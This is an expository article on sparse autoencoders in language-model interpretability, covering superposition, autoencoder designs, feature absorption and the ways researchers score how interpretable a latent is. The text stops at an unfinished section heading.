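# Interpretability as a test of sparse autoencoders, and whether manifold features pass it as well as single directions

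## Sparse autoencoders and why their features need judging

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining their internal workings. Nobody has a list of the parts that a given language model really uses, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's output against one. Instead, they mostly test whether a person or another language model can say in a few words what each part stands for. They developed this test for parts that consist of a single direction with a single strength, but some concepts may not take that form. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle, with each day at its own place, and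 it is much less clear what it would take to understand a part of that kind.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and the natural way to start is to look at which inputs make each neuron's output large.

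Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In an older example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

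The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses about how networks store features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its strength. Only the storage has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of the words, but the network stores the result as some amount of a particular direction. We might expect networks to store features this way because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activation, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step. Other storage schemes would take several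 layers to undo.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also store more features than their activations have dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature can make others appear weakly present. This interference is rare and does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

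Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A neuron in such a network is one axis of a space that holds more features than it has dimensions, so several unrelated features will have some component along it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the toy network could not show how much of this carries over to large networks.

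Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. Bricken and colleagues therefore stopped trying to build networks with clean neurons and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary networks after training.

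### How the autoencoder works

Take an activation $x$. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, computes one weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ for each of its units, or latents, and adds a bias. A non-linearity follows. In the original design this is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

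The result $f$ is the sparse code. It has one number per latent, the latent's activation value, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent $i$ has a fixed decoder direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

By design, this has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds and training goes well, the $d_i$ should align with the network's feature directions. Since superposition implies more features than dimensions, the autoencoder usually has many more latents than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons they studied.

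Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, here the L1 norm, which adds up the values of all the latents and is weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given method and number of latents, a sparser code generally means a worse reconstruction. The decoder directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every value in the code and doubling every direction, which would neither make the code sparser nor change the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, went further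 and used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, on the view that the same direction should both detect a feature and define it.

Later variants mostly change how the code becomes sparse. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the values as well as their number, so training pushes the values of active latents too low. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents regardless of how large their values are. BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activations, so one token can use more latents than another. After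 training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange their latents in a hierarchy, with smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

### Why a good reconstruction proves little

None of these losses measures whether features are meaningful. Training uses activations without labels, in the hope that their sparsest description will also be the true one. Cunningham and colleagues give this hope some support, citing experiments and theory showing that an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. But those results depend on conditions that nobody can check in a real language model, and it is easy to construct cases where a perfect score is meaningless. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an autoencoder has unlimited latents, but only one may be active at a time. It could place a latent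 at every point in the space and reconstruct every activation exactly with the sparsest possible code, yet the result would have no structure.

The problem also arises at finite size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for about the simplest data possible, where every activation is some multiple $a$ of one direction $v$. The obvious solution is a latent that points along $v$, but two latents that point along $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$ also work, where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the $u$ parts cancel and the $v$ parts add up to $av$. (A mirrored pair handles negative $a$.) The error is zero for every angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many TopK autoencoders reconstruct the data perfectly. Near 90 degrees, neither latent points close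 to $v$. A second autoencoder that uses a different $u$ will have directions almost at right angles to those of the first, and we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them because it is zero for both. An L1 penalty would help, because the latents' values grow with the angle, but TopK has no such penalty.

Some ambiguities come from the data itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

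In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The autoencoders' settings matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Reconstruction was measured by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a guess no better than the average activation. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders reached about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

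When some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These percentages may not apply to real models, whose features are unlikely to be random directions. The comparison between types is harder to dismiss, since autoencoders with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in the share of features they recovered.

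With a language model, there is no list of 3,200 directions to check against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss guides most machine learning. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but it did not track how understandable the latents seemed. They instead relied on a mix of signals, and the first on their list was whether the latents looked interpretable when inspected manually. Cunningham and colleagues had thousands of latents to assess, so they automated the inspection by having a language model write a description of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activity on other text.

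This test is indirect. It assumes that a latent that matches a real feature, such as text in Arabic script, should be easy to describe, and that an arbitrary mixture of features should not. The assumption could fail in two ways. Elhage and colleagues warn that a network may well use features that people do not yet understand, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure learned by a protein-folding model. A latent can also have a simple, plausible description while its boundaries are wrong.

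### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger autoencoder uses several latents for a feature that a smaller one covers with a single latent. Bricken and colleagues saw it with base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. The one with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters within base64 and another mainly to digits. The third looked arbitrary until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. The autoencoder with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

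They suspect that the finer latents are closer to the network's true features, and that a small autoencoder merges features which the network stores very near each other. But the finer latents might instead be compounds that exist only because of the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a single latent represents a common combination of features than when several latents represent its parts. Readers can make sense of each of the base64 latents, so interpretability alone does not decide between the two accounts.

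Firm evidence shows that the sparsity penalty can distort latents in this way, at least where one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a latent for tokens starting with "S". This latent is active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They call this feature absorption, in which a general latent stops being active on some cases it should cover and a more specific latent takes over its role there.

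Absorption lowers the loss. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1, two separate latents reconstruct the word with a total value of 2. One latent pointing midway between the two directions reconstructs it just as exactly with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is lower. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but found absorption when one occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. Someone who looked only at text that activates the "S" latent would see nothing wrong with it.

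The latents discussed so far have one direction each, so it is at least clear what an explanation must cover. A latent for "Wednesday" has one number on each token, which should be high where Wednesday comes up and zero elsewhere, and a short phrase can describe that. Suppose the network represents the seven days as points around a circle, a simple case of what later sections define as a manifold feature, and an autoencoder treats the plane of this circle as one unit. The unit has two numbers on each token. They give a distance from the centre, which might show how strongly the text involves a weekday, and a position around the circle, which shows which day it is. The phrase "days of the week" describes the distance but leaves out the position, including the fact that Wednesday is between Tuesday and Thursday. Can a person or a language model interpret that position as easily as the single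 number of the "Wednesday" latent, and how could we measure whether they have done so?

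## What it means to call a feature interpretable

Researchers have used "interpretable" to mean several things. For a latent that seems to stand for Wednesday, it could mean that the latent is active only where Wednesday comes up, that it is active everywhere Wednesday comes up, or that it makes the model more likely to predict words that go with Wednesday. A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another.

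### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues separated two questions about what activates a latent. Specificity is the share of a latent's activity that falls on inputs fitting its explanation. Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the explanation on which the latent is active. For a latent $i$ with value $f_i(x)$ on input $x$, and an explanation $E$,

$$\text{specificity} = P(x \text{ fits } E \mid f_i(x) > 0)$$

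$$\text{sensitivity} = P(f_i(x) > 0 \mid x \text{ fits } E)$$

Elsewhere in machine learning these quantities usually go by the names precision and recall.

To measure either one, we need an independent way to tell which inputs fit the explanation. Bricken and colleagues picked a few latents for which a simple program could do this. One responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its characters. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

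The latent missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent for Arabic script was active in those five places. Where a character took up several tokens, the latent was typically active only on the last. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the program's output was 0.74. Both missed Arabic text and activity on other text would lower this figure. Bricken and colleagues cared more about specificity, because a latent that is active almost only on one rare kind of text can't be polysemantic in the usual way, even if it misses much of that text.

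The 81% figure also hides a large difference between strong and weak activations. Only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script when the latent was barely active, while 98% were when its value was above 5. The weak activations cast doubt on calling it an Arabic latent. Bricken and colleagues argue that the strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions more, and most of the latent's total activity does come from Arabic text. But they also note that if a latent points at a slight angle to the feature the network uses, other features could activate it weakly. The non-Arabic tokens among the weak activations might therefore be a sign that the direction is slightly wrong, which the strongest examples alone would not show.

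### One meaning or several

An explanation can have perfect specificity and sensitivity and still describe a latent with two meanings. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the example of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that is active on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. "Socrates or Los Angeles" would describe exactly when it is active, but, much as with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, we could not tell from its activity which of the two unrelated things was present.

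Whether an explanation needs the word "or" depends partly on our vocabulary, so ruling out every explanation that contains it isn't a reliable test for a single meaning. The Arabic latent responds to Arabic, Farsi or Urdu, but all three languages use the same script. Similarly, "Monday or Tuesday or Wednesday", continued through the week, lists seven things that also form a single familiar concept. Zhang and Wang therefore define a single meaning relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe the whole of such a set for a real language model. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, are more pessimistic about definitions, citing a long line of work on the impossibility of giving necessary and sufficient conditions for many natural categories. They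 prefer to measure what people can tell apart.

A latent that is active on most tokens raises the opposite problem. If a latent is active on 95% of tokens, the explanation "any text" has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 95% but is uninformative. High specificity is only impressive when the concept is rare, as Arabic script was. If a latent that is almost always active means anything, its meaning must lie in what makes it strongly rather than weakly active. Zhang and Wang note that we can't find this out by testing only whether the latent is active, because there are almost no inactive examples for comparison.

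### What activates a latent and what it changes

A latent's effects on the rest of the network can also be interpretable or not. Bricken and colleagues wanted both what activates a latent and what it affects to make sense, and the two to agree. They checked the effects of the Arabic latent in three ways. First, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's later weights to estimate how the latent shifts the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Most tokens had weights near zero, but a small separate group, mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them, had much higher weights. Second, they set the latent to zero throughout a passage, which made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. Third, they held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the output matched their interpretation.

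Autoencoder training doesn't use these effects, so the agreement between the two sides is good evidence that the model uses the latent's direction. Without that agreement, the latent might only reflect a pattern in the text. This case was unusually easy, though, because the model had only one layer, which made a latent's effect on the logits close to linear. In a deeper model, later layers would transform that effect before it reached the output.

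Sometimes a feature's effect on the output is easier to describe than the inputs that activate it. One latent in the smallest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained is most active on "the" in mathematical text, but also on words like "special" and "this". The latent makes nouns such as "denominator" more likely, which explains the mix of inputs, since all of these words can come before a mathematical noun.

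Zhang and Wang found a pair of latents with different inputs and similar effects, in an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the text examined, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was naturally active. Both additions raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the logits as a whole were also very similar. An explanation based on inputs would describe each latent correctly but would not show that the two do nearly the same thing. This is one pair tested on 18 prompts, so it shows only that latents with different inputs can have similar effects. A later section takes up the separate question of whether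 interpretable latents are useful for changing a model's behaviour, known as steering.

### Human ratings

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without knowing which he was looking at. The team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if the rater sees only the strongest examples. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

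The rubric had a maximum of 14 points. After forming an interpretation, the rater gave

- up to 3 points for confidence in it,
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it,
- up to 3 for how well the tokens that the unit made more likely fitted it,
- 1 if some of those tokens did not fit but had clearly smaller effects than the ones that did, and
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

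The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the single point does not apply when all the output tokens fit. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

The gap is so large that it is hard to doubt the latents were easier to understand than the neurons. The absolute scores are less informative because they come from one rater and add together things that can vary separately. A confident rater could give the Socrates and Los Angeles latent full marks for confidence, inputs and outputs, for a total of 11 even with no points for specificity. The rubric also has no item for sensitivity, so the "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues found to be inactive on "short" would lose no points for missing that word.

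The next human studies compared autoencoder designs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design that separates deciding which latents are active from calculating how active they are. In their blinded study, raters answered No, Maybe or Yes to whether a latent was interpretable. The new design was comparable to the standard one, with some subjective differences between raters.

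Later that year, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a larger comparison for their JumpReLU paper. They used 81 autoencoders, three for each combination of three designs (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU), three layers and three places within a layer. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, the 81 autoencoders had about 131,000 latents each and were trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Five blinded raters saw examples from each latent's full range of activation and gave similar ratings to all three designs.

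The three designs may be equally good, or ratings of this kind may not capture the differences that matter. TopK recovered far more of the true features than JumpReLU in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues. But a rater who sees one latent at a time could find nearly every latent coherent in both cases, and could not tell which features were missing.

Work on image models produced a test that needs no verbal explanation. As Klindt and colleagues describe it, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it very little. Participants then chose which of two new images also strongly activates the neuron. The neuron's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The test measures whether people can predict a neuron's behaviour from examples, even if they can't say what the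 images have in common. This could be useful for a manifold feature, since a few examples might convey a position on a curve better than a phrase would.

The experiment cost $12,000, and Klindt and colleagues tried to replace the participants with a program that picks the new image most similar to any of the nine that strongly activate the unit. They measured how well it matched people's choices using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The AUC was at most 0.71, in the earlier layers of the image model, so they called their method a good first proxy. With the program, accuracy was often at its maximum when the new images were extreme cases, and it fell when they activated the unit less strongly. So even with a forced choice, a unit's score depends on how much of its range the examples cover.

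Language models now do most of the rating, using methods that the next section describes. In recent work, people more often check a sample of the automated output than rate latents themselves.

### Whether the latent or its explanation is at fault

When a latent is inactive on text that fits its explanation, the explanation may be too broad, or the latent may miss some cases. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 had a correlation of only 0.38 with their program for recognising base64. They attributed most of the mismatch to the program, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the autoencoder had a separate latent. Their program for DNA sequences was too strict, rejecting sequences with spaces between the letters even though the latent was active on them.

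Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) argue in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that this distinction matters more for latents than for neurons. If a neuron's behaviour does not match an explanation, the explanation is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. A latent comes from a separate training process and may not closely match anything in the model. For example, "starts with S, except for the word 'short'" would accurately explain a defective latent.

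They therefore measured sensitivity without writing any explanation. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it: the 10 strongest they found and 5 sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. When they also gave the model an automated description of the latent, its texts became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

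The method works only for some latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that were often inactive once the surrounding text was cut to 10 tokens on each side. In the main experiment, on a *Gemma Scope* autoencoder with about a million latents, this left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled.

Most of these latents had high sensitivity. The correlation between sensitivity and an automated interpretability score was only 0.24. Latents with high sensitivity but a low interpretability score usually looked fine on inspection, and the automated score seemed to be wrong. The opposite cases are more worrying. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. This problem is not typical, at least among latents that are common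 and simple enough to pass the filter.

These numbers mean little if the new texts were poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people check them, although a language model does nearly all the other work in the study. The annotators, who included at least one of the authors, compared each of 102 texts with several passages that activate the latent, without knowing where the text came from. They called 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate it "indistinguishable" from those passages, against 83% of real activating passages, and rated only one of the 62 unrelated. As a control, they also judged texts written for a different latent, and rated all of these unrelated or only weakly related.

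Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew. *Gemma Scope* autoencoders with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which were meant to avoid the problems of large size. Earlier work had found that automated interpretability scores improve with size, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would not notice that the latents were missing more of the cases they should cover. Absorption is one likely cause, because a larger autoencoder has more of the specific latents that produce it.

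The method would probably miss much of the absorption that occurs. The "starts with S" latent would lose points for its gap only if "short" were the word tested in one of the 10 new texts. A high score therefore rules out large gaps in a latent's coverage but not small ones.

### Atomic interpretable units

A set of latents could describe the model badly even if every latent had one meaning and covered it fully, for instance if a hundred of them meant the same thing. Zhang and Wang propose judging the whole set by whether it forms what they call an atomic interpretable unit basis, a set of units to which we can attribute parts of a model's behaviour without breaking the units down further.

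Ideally, each latent stands for exactly one concept and each concept has exactly one latent. Four of their five criteria follow from this: no two latents duplicate each other, every concept has a latent, every latent has a single meaning, and no latent is unused. The fifth is that few latents should be active at once, because people couldn't follow an explanation with a thousand terms. The number of latents must also suit the number of concepts. Too few would leave some concepts missing or sharing a latent, and too many would leave some latents unused or redundant.

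Zhang and Wang's main complaint about existing evaluations is that they average over latents as if all of them mattered equally. Some latents account for far more of the activity than others. They measure this by dominance, the latent's share of all activity on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Zhang and Wang rank latents by their average dominance and sample from each quarter of the ranking. A language model writes an explanation of each sampled latent. A language model then receives the explanation and three new examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range, and orders them by activation strength. The score is the share of trials with the order exactly right, which would be one in six by guessing. Because the test uses activation strength, it can be applied to a latent that is active on nearly every token, and it can detect an explanation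 that is wrong about what makes a latent strong. For 80 synthetic latents, Zhang and Wang compared the correct explanation with one that swapped middle and high activation. Their test scored the correct explanation higher every time, while tests based only on whether a latent is active did so at most 22 times.

They applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest, and scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders. The gap was clearest for BatchTopK, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant scored 69.9%. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant gap, possibly because the versions tested had more latents active at once. Dominant latents were also more often near-duplicates. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times as many close matches among the decoder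 directions as the average active latent.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the latents that contribute most are systematically less interpretable. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, since it also appeared in synthetic data where the concepts were known and no language model acted as judge. But the average gap in scores is small, at 2.3 percentage points. They also measure contribution by dominance, a latent's share of the activity in the code, which may not match its influence on the model's output. Most of the language models they tested were small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, although the gap also appeared in further tests on models with up to 32 billion.

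None of the five criteria requires a unit to be a single direction, so in principle they could apply to a block that holds the whole circle of weekdays. Whether the block has one meaning or seven would depend on the level of detail we chose. The ranking test is harder to apply to such a block. We could rank examples by their distance from the centre of the circle, but not by their position around it, because no day of the week ranks highest.

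## How automated interpretability scores are computed

Most automated scores come from the same basic procedure. Researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record where a latent is active. They show some of the active passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation of what the passages have in common. A second model, the judge, reads the explanation and predicts the latent's activity on passages the explainer did not see. The score measures how closely these predictions match the true activity. Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, and researchers working on sparse autoencoders adopted it the same year.

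The score depends on the explainer and the judge as well as the latent, so a low score does not show which of the three caused it. Versions of the procedure differ mainly in what the judge has to predict, and the same latent can score well on one version and badly on another.

### Writing the explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of the whole procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded latents' activity over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked and their activation values listed after each passage. The prompt also included worked examples. In one, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample explanation is "Common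 idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". They estimated that explaining a million latents this way would cost $200.

The choice of passages affects the explanation. For one latent, the passages with the strongest activations led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from its full range of activations led to one that also covered "buff" and the television show "Buffy". The narrow explanation scored 0.74 on one of the tests described below, and the wider one scored 0.93. The wider explanation predicts the latent's activations better, but it also suggests that the latent responds to a string of letters with several meanings.

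Sampling from the full range can also produce a worse explanation. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, it led to a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.54. Using only the strongest passages made the pattern clear and raised the score to 0.89. On average, though, Paulo and colleagues got better scores by sampling from the full range. Explanations based on only the strongest passages were better at ruling out inactive text but missed more of the weakly active passages. Testing them on only the strongest passages would not reveal this weakness. Human evaluations often can't reveal it either, because crowdsourced ratings typically cover only the inputs that activate a unit most, according to *Beyond Top Activations*.

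### Simulation

In simulation, the original test, the judge predicts the latent's value on every token of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $s_t$ and the true values $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It can also be negative.

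Cunningham and colleagues used this test on their autoencoders. They took 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled each latent's values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from 5 of the 20 most strongly activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then predicted the values on 10 other fragments, 5 strongly activating and 5 random. They skipped any latent active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000.

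For the first five latents in one autoencoder, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring latent as responding to the number 5, and weakly to personal names and some nouns. A latent for the letter W scored 0.55, and one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. The explanation for the latent with the negative score was "actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to almost any sentence.

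Simulation is the most demanding of the common tests because the judge has to predict both the position and the strength of each activation. But the correlation depends heavily on the largest values. Suppose a latent's true values on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4. A judge that predicts 10 on the third token and zero elsewhere scores 0.88, despite missing one of the two activations. If it predicts 10 on the last token instead, it scores only 0.29. An explanation can therefore score well without accounting for a latent's weaker activations, which are often the ones that don't fit the explanation.

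The choice of test fragments adds to this problem. Half of the 10 fragments are chosen for their strong activations, because a random sample of the same size, only 640 tokens, would rarely include a strong activation of a rare latent. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores were much lower. Even the random fragments had to contain some variation in the latent's value, so the test never included a fragment on which the latent was completely inactive, and an explanation could be far too broad without lowering the score.

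### The first comparison with other directions

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scores to compare their latents with four other ways of choosing directions. They worked with the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The alternatives were

- the individual coordinates of that vector,
- random directions,
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and
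- independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve.

They scored 150 features from each method. In the early layers, the autoencoder's latents had far higher average scores than any of the alternatives, but this advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. The individual coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

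The latents' advantage does not seem to come from the test setup. It remained when the test used only random fragments, although every method scored lower. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded that the advantage was not caused by latents having thresholds, which let them ignore small amounts of their directions. It is unclear from their results why the advantage fades in later layers. Autoencoders may work less well there, or later latents may be easier to explain by their effects on the output, which the explainer never saw.

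This comparison did not include neurons, because the residual stream has none. In layers that do have neurons, many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others were never active. In some autoencoders with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active often enough to be scored. Paulo and colleagues later found that latents clearly outscored neurons in larger models, even when they made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones on each token.

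The comparison gave researchers a reason to use the score to evaluate autoencoders, because it showed that the score could distinguish a method designed to undo superposition from other methods, at least in early layers. Distinguishing one autoencoder from another is harder because the differences are smaller.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly help us tell whether a latent is active. A typical latent is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting zero where it is inactive and its average value where it is active would capture most of its variation. (This would not work for the latents that Zhang and Wang found to be active on nearly every token.) Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's numerical predictions with yes-or-no answers and included passages on which the latent is inactive.

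In detection, the judge reads an explanation and five passages and says which passages activate the latent, without having to say where in the passage the activation occurs. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each latent on 100 passages that activate it, 10 from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74. When explanations were assigned to latents at random, the median was 0.51.

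Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens. The judge again reads five passages, now with some tokens marked in each, and says whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. In active passages the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent, and in inactive passages they are other tokens. For the explanation "the tight end position in American football", the correct answer is yes if "tight end" is marked, but no if "about" and "men" are marked, even if the passage is about football. The median fuzzing score for the same autoencoder was 0.76.

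Because fuzzing marks particular tokens, an explanation can score well without describing the context that matters. One latent had a fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Its explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The judge could see that a marked "is" fitted this description, but without the marks it could not tell which passages would activate the latent. Many passages contain such verbs, and the explanation did not include what distinguishes the ones that activate it.

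Fuzzing is also easier than simulation, because the marks already narrow down the choice of tokens. A latent for web addresses with query parameters (the part of an address that requests specific data) scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the judge only had to recognise that the marked text was part of an address, but for simulation it had to work out which parts activated the latent, and the explanation did not include that information.

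Unlike Zhang and Wang's ranking test, neither detection nor fuzzing asks how strong an activation is.

### Surprisal, embedding and intervention

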